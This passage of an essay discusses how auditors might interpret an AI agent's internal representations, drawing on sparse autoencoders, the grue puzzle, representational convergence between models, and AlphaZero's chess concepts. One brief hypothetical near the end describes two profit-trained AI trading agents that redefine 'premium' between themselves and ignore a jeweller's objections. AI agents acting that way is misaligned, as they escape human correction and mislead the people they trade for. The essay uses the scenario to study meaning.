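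Sparse autoencoders also don't find a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the directions from different runs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if the two were similar enough. Only 30% were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 directions trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one trained on Pythia 160M. Many unshared directions had clear meanings, so each run missed some features that another run would have found. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent, but Paulo and Belrose still conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a universal list of what the model uses.

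This would be worse for the auditors than disagreeing about English and French. If each trained an autoencoder on the same agent with the same data, they might still rank two contents differently because their training runs started from different random numbers.

### Are there atoms after all?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that these results are compatible with a single underlying vocabulary. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up a small number of features from a fixed dictionary. They measure a dictionary by its size (the total number of features) and its description length (the largest number of features needed for any one text).

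If texts combine the features in enough different ways and strengths, no exact dictionary has a shorter description length than the true one, and any exact dictionary with the same size and description length is the same dictionary. Any smaller exact dictionary has a description length at least twice as great. In the paper's example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, she would need another word, such as "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. Using the ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" takes fewer words in the long run.

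Their theory also predicts that autoencoders of increasing size should recover the most common features first and then keep them. To test this, they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had counterparts in every larger autoencoder. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some broad features that had split into narrower ones in medium-sized autoencoders reappeared in larger autoencoders.

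This is good evidence that autoencoders find something stable, but it doesn't give the auditors their canonical language yet. The uniqueness theorem assumes that an exact dictionary exists, which is what sceptics doubt. The experiments left many features unmatched and didn't use models that converse or act. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between runs as dictionaries grew, which Peng and colleagues would have to explain as a failure of training or a poor choice of sparsity (how many features may be active at once). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can function well even if its features aren't reproducible, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports features with hidden multiple meanings and features that duplicate each other.

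### Green and grue in the model's terms

Suppose that Peng and colleagues are right and the purchasing agent has a unique set of basic features. This would help with part of Goodman's puzzle. Say the agent represents a stone by adding a vector for whether anyone observes it, o or u, to a vector for its colour, g or b. Could we describe its activations equally well with "grue" and "bleen"? We would need new vectors o′ and u′ for being observed or unobserved, and r and n for grue and bleen, such that

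- o′ + r = o + g, for an observed green stone;
- o′ + n = o + b, for an observed blue stone;
- u′ + r = u + b, for an unobserved blue stone; and
- u′ + n = u + g, for an unobserved green stone.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r − n = g − b. Subtracting the fourth from the third gives r − n = b − g. Both can hold only if g = b, and then the agent couldn't tell green from blue. So the vocabulary of "grue" and "bleen" doesn't fit, even though Goodman's two vocabularies are equally simple in form.

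Researchers studying a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello first described the board's squares as black or white. By looking inside the network, they learned that it stores the board more simply in terms of "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Friedman and Duede note that the two descriptions give very different results. Although "mine" is basic for the network, its definition by colour has the same form as the definition of grue, since a piece is "mine" if it is black on black's turn or white on white's turn.

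The researchers could do this because they knew the position on the board each time. The calculation above for the sealed crate, however, assumed that u + g represents an unobserved green stone. On the rival interpretation, it represents an unobserved blue one, so the vector that observed and unobserved stones share would stand for being grue, and "green" would be the word that doesn't match a single vector. The agent's features show that it carries something over from the stones it has seen to the stones it hasn't, but not whether it carries over greenness or grueness. Either property would take one feature to express, so counting features can't break the tie.

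The agent's features could count against the interpretation that it has no opinion about the unseen stones. Suppose feature g is active both when the camera shows green stones and when the agent considers the crate, and altering g changes whether the agent buys. If we assume the feature has the same content both times, the agent represents the stones in the crate as having the colour it has seen before, whether we call that green or grue. This assumption is close to the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein require of beliefs, and without it the internal evidence doesn't count against the interpretation.

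### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think researchers should begin with behaviour and use internal methods as a supplement. They borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody could discover flight by studying a single feather, but someone who has watched birds fly can ask what their feathers contribute. Researchers studying weakly electric fish, for example, had applied electrical signals to the whole body. Observing the fish hunt showed that such signals came mainly from other fish, while signals from prey reached a smaller area of the body. When the researchers applied signals to a small area, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

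For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the conversation, the instructions, the available tools and how much of the earlier exchange the model can see. One reason is that probes may not distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A builder who doesn't believe a beam is weak might still accept that it is and add a support. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief should depend on evidence and remain stable across situations. An internal signal that guides the purchasing agent's choices could reflect either belief or acceptance.

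The auditors could investigate this by raising the cost of a bad purchase, offering the agent new records, or asking about the crate when the agent has nothing to buy. If the signal for "the stones are green" changed with the cost of a bad purchase while the evidence stayed the same, that would be some evidence that the agent accepts the claim rather than believes it. It still wouldn't settle whether the claim was about green stones or blue ones.

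## Do human standards of naturalness suit representations unlike ours?

We had two main reasons to think that the purchasing agent expects green stones and not grue ones. Green has the shorter definition, and anybody with the agent's records ought to expect green. Neither reason is based on how the agent itself learns. Williams points out that our theories of rationality often assume that beliefs have a language-like structure. Such assumptions help him explain why natural properties are magnets for human concepts. He thinks we could make similar predictions about an alien psychology, but we would need either to know how alien minds are structured and what is rational for them, or to have a theory of rationality that assumes nothing about the thinker, and we don't yet have either.

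The contents of an AI system's beliefs might be unfamiliar too. Lewis expected the interpreter to state each of Karl's beliefs in a sentence of our language or Karl's. Chalmers allows for beliefs that neither language can express. He suggests that we may need new notation to record them, and that even this might capture them imperfectly. He also accepts that AI systems may follow different psychological principles from ours. But he expects even an unfamiliar system to do what it believes will get it what it wants, since this is plausibly part of having beliefs and desires.

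An auditor could therefore use any of three standards to rank contents:

- the *world standard*, on which a content is more natural if it marks real similarities between things and appears in laws;
- the *human standard*, on which it is more natural if people readily extend it from a few examples to new cases; and
- the *model standard*, on which it is more natural if the model in question, given its architecture and training, readily extends it.

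Weatherson's distinction between M-naturalness and E-naturalness already separates the world standard from something like the human one. Researchers could measure the model standard by training a model on examples that fit two patterns, then checking which pattern it follows in cases where the two give different answers. If all three standards gave the same ranking, auditors could use whichever was easiest to apply.

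### Patterns that people don't notice

Researchers can often make an image classifier call a dog a cat by changing a photograph so slightly that nobody sees the difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the classifier may be responding to real information. They slightly altered photographs until a classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label, then treated the wrong labels as correct. To a person, the resulting collection was full of mislabelled pictures, such as dogs labelled as cats.

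They then trained a new classifier on this collection alone, and it did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with the right labels. The new classifier must have learned to recognize cats from the faint patterns in the altered photographs, so these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. People shown the same collection would have learned nothing useful about cats, because they would have looked at the shapes and ignored the patterns.

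The human and model standards clearly diverge here. To apply the world standard, we would need to know where the patterns come from. Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), asks whether such features are reliable objects of scientific study or just artefacts of how networks process images. Even an artefact can be informative. A lens flare comes from the camera and not the scene, but someone who understands flares can use one to work out where the sun was.

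If a faint pattern comes from the structure of cats' fur, it marks a real similarity between cats, and biologists might want a name for it. If it comes from the cameras, or from how people collected the photographs, it is a poor basis for conclusions about cats, however well it predicts the labels in that collection. Our failure to notice a pattern is not evidence for either explanation, but testing the classifier on photographs from other sources would help distinguish them.

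### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can test unfamiliar concepts in chess, because a concept that helps to win games is unlikely to be a quirk of the data. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't.

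When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores several possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with its activations along a weaker one, z⁻. They searched for a direction v that used few of the activations and satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, so that the preferred continuation always scored at least as high. They then applied two filters to the directions they found. To check that a concept was new, they asked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. To check that it was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others.

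Four grandmasters, all world title winners, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first ones. With so few players, all of whom saw the solutions, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The grandmasters might also have learned a rule in familiar terms that happened to pick the same moves. Still, the results suggest that people can learn to extend patterns that they don't extend at first, so the human standard can change with training.

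AlphaZero also discovered concepts that people already had. It can't have copied them, because it didn't learn from human games. According to earlier research described in The Decoder, AlphaZero learned the values of the pieces first, then acquired much basic opening knowledge in a short period, and then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of training steps.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter model that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, and with 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the low accuracy shows only that their methods detected human concepts less reliably there. The deeper layers might use unfamiliar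 concepts, store familiar ones in a more complicated form, or have discarded whatever no longer mattered for choosing a move.

### New words for machine concepts

If a model uses concepts that we lack, describing them in English may mislead us. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend inventing new words for such concepts. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that researchers at OpenAI found in a network. Its activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, so "sentiment" was an obvious name for what it detected. Hewitt and colleagues would call it "sentiment_M", with M for machine, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet discovered.

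This would be a useful precaution for probes that researchers describe as detecting truth. It wouldn't settle what a signal is about, since "truth_M" could name truth, popular opinion or something else. Hewitt and colleagues also want new words to be useful in communication. They gave a language model new words with trainable meanings and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another let them ask for more varied answers. That is good evidence that the model responded to the new words as intended, but people with quite different concepts can respond correctly to the same instruction.

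Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe new concepts by combining existing words, but they think the descriptions would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". Convenience is a good reason to coin words, but each new word would also raise the parochial eligibility of the content it expresses, as adding "spork" to the dictionary did.

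They also consider the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve. They reply that it may have narrowed while machines were approaching human performance, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it. AlphaZero's new chess concepts support this, but many researchers have found increasing agreement among models trained in very different ways.

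### How similar are different models' representations?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On their hypothesis, pictures and text both reflect the same world, and models trained on either will come to represent that world in the same way.

To test this, they compared models that had learned only from images with models that had learned only from text. Suppose we have a collection of photographs with captions. For each photograph, we list the k others that the vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, we list the k others that the language model represents most similarly. The score for that item is

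number of items on both lists ÷ k,

and the overall score is the average over all items. If k is 5 and the lists for a picture of a dog share two items, that picture scores 0.4. The models don't need the same number of neurons or the same kind of input, because the measure only uses which items each model places close together.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise or something important. They suggest that representations converge because fewer of them work well as the number of tasks grows, larger models are better at finding the best one, and networks tend to fit their data in simple ways. This preference for simplicity resembles Lewis's constraint, but it affects which representation a network learns, not which interpretation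 of the network is correct.

They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. There, each kind of data is a perfect code for events, with exactly one picture and one sentence for each event. Suppose a model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b will be, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b occur together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))].

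If every picture had its own matching sentence, replacing the pictures with the sentences wouldn't change how often events occur together, so the picture model and the text model would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match this neatly. Huh and colleagues mention that words may not convey what it is like to see a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech."

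*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related result for a family of models that researchers use in practice. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training pairs relate the same states of that world, the two models' representations are identical except for a rotation.

Neither proof shows what the representations are about. Lewis's exchange of worlds was also one-to-one and kept every probability the same. If we exchange events in pairs and give each its partner's probabilities, the formula gives the same similarities as before. So even if two models' representations matched perfectly, we could still interpret both as representing the ordinary events or both as representing the exchanged ones.

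Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion using Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an inner state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also causes it. The state might represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and be accurate in both cases. If two models have this state and the same horse causes it in both, we can't tell from their agreement whether both misrepresent the horse.

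### Does the agreement survive better tests?

The score of 0.16 came from a collection of 1,024 images. In a collection that small, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared one vision model with one language model on collections of different sizes. Using ten nearest neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Using only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

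Koepke and colleagues explain the drop with pictures of cars. In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased k in proportion to the collection, agreement stayed roughly the same. They conclude that the models agree about broad categories but organise the details within each category differently. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show this drop.

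*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found other problems with measures of similarity. Unrelated models share an average of k ÷ (n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours by chance, where n is the size of the collection. For ten neighbours among 1,024 images, that is about 1%. But for some measures that compare whole representations at once, the chance score grows with the number of dimensions, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score because they have more pairs of layers.

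To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, and compared the real score with the best score from each shuffle. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall structure but remained for measures of which items are near each other. They therefore propose that models are converging only on local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

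*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this. The correction itself can remove the trend in overall structure when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers, so overall structure may still be converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others both in what they compare and in whether they capture local or overall structure.

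The quality of the captions also matters. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models no longer agreed more with vision models as they improved. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement kept rising if the captions described the images well. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 for detailed ones written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length only lowered the correlation to 0.59. Agreement had no significant correlation with performance on a test of mathematical reasoning.

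With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, while pairs trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5. The agreement between models that learned from pictures and models that learned from words is therefore real but far from complete. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the meanings they share also match human judgments, including some subtle distinctions. This gives an auditor some reason to trust the human standard when a signal might be about either dogs or cars, but much weaker reason to trust it on fine distinctions, such as the one between a claim being true and people calling it true.

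### Natural abstractions

According to the alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most of the detail in one part of the world doesn't affect distant parts, and a much smaller summary captures what does. He expects a wide variety of minds, including people and AI systems, to use roughly the same summaries as concepts.

Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise with the idea of a *natural latent*. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two large batches of tosses of the same biased coin. In its simplest form, a variable L is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

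- mediation: once we know L, learning about X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂; and
- redundancy: we can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The coin's bias nearly satisfies both. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias accurately.

Suppose another mind uses a different variable, M, which also satisfies mediation. By redundancy, L is a function of X₁ and also of X₂. Once we know M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so L must be independent of itself. This is possible only if knowing M leaves L with one possible value, so M determines L. If M also satisfies redundancy, the same argument shows that L determines M. The two minds' variables then carry exactly the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

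This result is useful because it applies even to minds with different brains and languages. But it assumes that the minds assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, which is a problem for green and grue. Let X₁ be the colours of the emeralds that somebody observes and X₂ the colours of the rest. For a mind that is sure that all emeralds have the same colour, that colour is a natural latent. Another mind might be sure that the unobserved emeralds are blue if the observed ones are green, and green if the observed ones are blue. For this mind, whether emeralds are grue or bleen is a natural latent, because it can work out the answer from either group and, once it knows the answer, can learn nothing more about one group from the other.

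We need probabilities to identify natural latents, so we can't use the latents to decide which probabilities the purchasing agent has. If we use actual frequencies, the conditions favour green, because unobserved emeralds are green. But then we are applying the world standard, and we still need a reason to think the agent's beliefs follow it.

### Where does the agreement come from?

Different explanations of convergence would support different standards. If models agree because they all learned the same structure in the world, that supports the world standard. If they agree because they all learned from data that people produced, the human standard should be a good guide to them, but perhaps not to systems trained on other data. If they agree because engineers built them in similar ways, the agreement may only show what is easy for that type of machine to learn.

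*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity between language models to shared architecture and the shared statistics of language. On one common measure, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612, so training had made them less alike. A high score is therefore not always evidence that models have discovered something about reality. But the untrained models may have scored high because they all received the same text, and an untrained network might pass on much of the structure of its input. Similar inputs can't explain agreement between a vision model, which receives pixels, and a language model, which receives words.

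Even so, people chose both the photographs and the captions. We take more pictures of dogs than of patches of gravel, and our captions mention what interests us. Huh and colleagues used how often colours occurred near each other in photographs to recover an arrangement of colours much like the one in human perception. Language models had learned a similar arrangement from text. These may not be independent discoveries of the same structure, because human vision had already shaped the photographs. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes respond to roughly those ranges of light, so the photographs left out much of what a bee could see.

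AlphaZero is better evidence that shared data isn't the whole explanation, since it learned the values of chess pieces without human games. People invented chess, but they didn't decide how useful a rook would be. But the researchers were looking for human concepts, so they were more likely to find those than others. Huh and colleagues raise the broader worry that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which alone could make AI look more human than it needs to be. Comparing models trained on recordings that nobody selected for human interest, from instruments that don't imitate human senses, would help separate these explanations.

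### Can a model inherit the meanings of our words?

Language models have a connection to human concepts that AlphaZero lacks, because they learned to use our words. In Williams's theory, sharing a public language affects what two thinkers believe as well as what they say. If both express a concept with the same word, we have to interpret the two concepts together. Chalmers remarks that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use, and refers to work by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Their *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) draws on the idea that a word's reference depends on its history in a community. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms, because other people's use connects the word to the trees.

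The link that Williams describes could break the tie over the sealed crate, which causal history alone couldn't do. If the jeweller's concept of green stands for green, and the agent uses the word "green" to express its own concept, interpreting the agent's concept as grue would give the two concepts different contents despite the shared word. But the link only passes on content that the jeweller's concept already has. Something else must make his concept stand for green, such as naturalness or the standards of good reasoning that apply to people.

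The argument is weaker for concepts that the agent doesn't put into words. A signal that affects which stones it buys might not correspond to any English word, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect of the sentiment neuron. Even if there is a suitable word, the agent could use it correctly while another representation guides its purchases. On Williams's theory, words get their content from thought. Sharing our words can therefore help determine what a model's thoughts are about, but it can't show that the model has any thoughts.

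Inheritance may also weaken as a model's use of words changes. People who say "elm" usually accept correction from someone who knows more about trees. Suppose two AI purchasing agents trade with each other for years, and their training rewards only profit. They might come to call a stone "premium" whenever the other agent is likely to accept it, and ignore a jeweller who objects. The word's human history would then be a poor guide to what the agents believe about a stone they call premium.

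### One signal, three contents

Suppose the purchasing agent also uses photographs to inspect stones. The auditors find an internal signal that was high for every emerald in the agent's records and low for every other stone. All those emeralds contained chromium, were green, and showed in photographs a faint texture that people don't notice. The other stones had none of these properties. The auditors therefore test the agent on stones that have only some of them.

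| Test stone | Chromium | Green | Texture | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emerald, texture blurred | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| Ruby with the texture | Yes | No | Yes | High |
| Emerald coloured by vanadium, with the texture | No | Yes | Yes | High |
| Ruby without the texture | Yes | No | No | Low |
| Emerald coloured by vanadium, without the texture | No | Yes | No | Low |
| Colourless stone with the texture | No | No | Yes | Low |

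The agent is wrong about two of these stones under each interpretation. If a high signal means that a stone contains chromium, the agent is wrong about the vanadium emerald with the texture and the ruby without it. If it means that a stone is green, the agent is wrong about the ruby with the texture and the vanadium emerald without it. If it means that a stone has the texture, the agent is wrong about the blurred emerald and the colourless stone.

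A high signal could also mean that a stone has at least two of the three properties. On that interpretation, the agent makes no mistakes. This is Fodor's disjunction problem. Auditors who use naturalness only to break ties would have to accept this interpretation. Those who weigh naturalness against fit, as Lewis did, could reject it as too contrived, but would then have to choose among the three simpler contents.

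The world standard favours chromium. Every chromium atom has 24 protons, so the element has a short physical definition, whereas a definition of green has to cover many mixtures of light. The human standard favours green, which is what people would notice first. To apply the model standard, the auditors could train copies of the agent to sort new stones by each property. If the copies needed 200 examples to learn chromium, 50 to learn green and 10 to learn the texture, the model standard would favour the texture.

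An auditor could defend choosing chromium by saying that the answer doesn't depend on who is interpreting the agent. This would be persuasive if the agent were trying to find out what its emeralds had in common chemically. But if the agent's reasoning doesn't involve chemistry, it is hard to see why its signal should be about an element. Chalmers made a similar point about "mass" and "weight".

The best reason to choose green would be evidence that the signal controls how the agent uses the word "green", since the agent would then express the concept publicly as we do. Green is easier for the jeweller to understand, which is a reason to hope that this interpretation is right but not to believe that it is.

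The texture would be the best choice if charity should take account of how a particular thinker learns. It may be reasonable for the agent to rely on a pattern that has served it well and that it can detect easily. But if whatever a model readily projects counts as natural, no model could project unreasonably, not even one that had learned to project a useless quirk of its training photographs. The auditors would need to add an independent requirement, such as that the pattern keeps predicting well in new photographs.

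The model standard also can't settle the older question about the sealed crate. An agent that extends green to unseen stones behaves exactly like one that extends grue to them, and both need the same number of examples to learn that behaviour. The auditors have to interpret the agent by some other standard before they can say which pattern it projects. Definition length and ordinary human reasoning both support green in this case, although they support different interpretations of the signal for emeralds.
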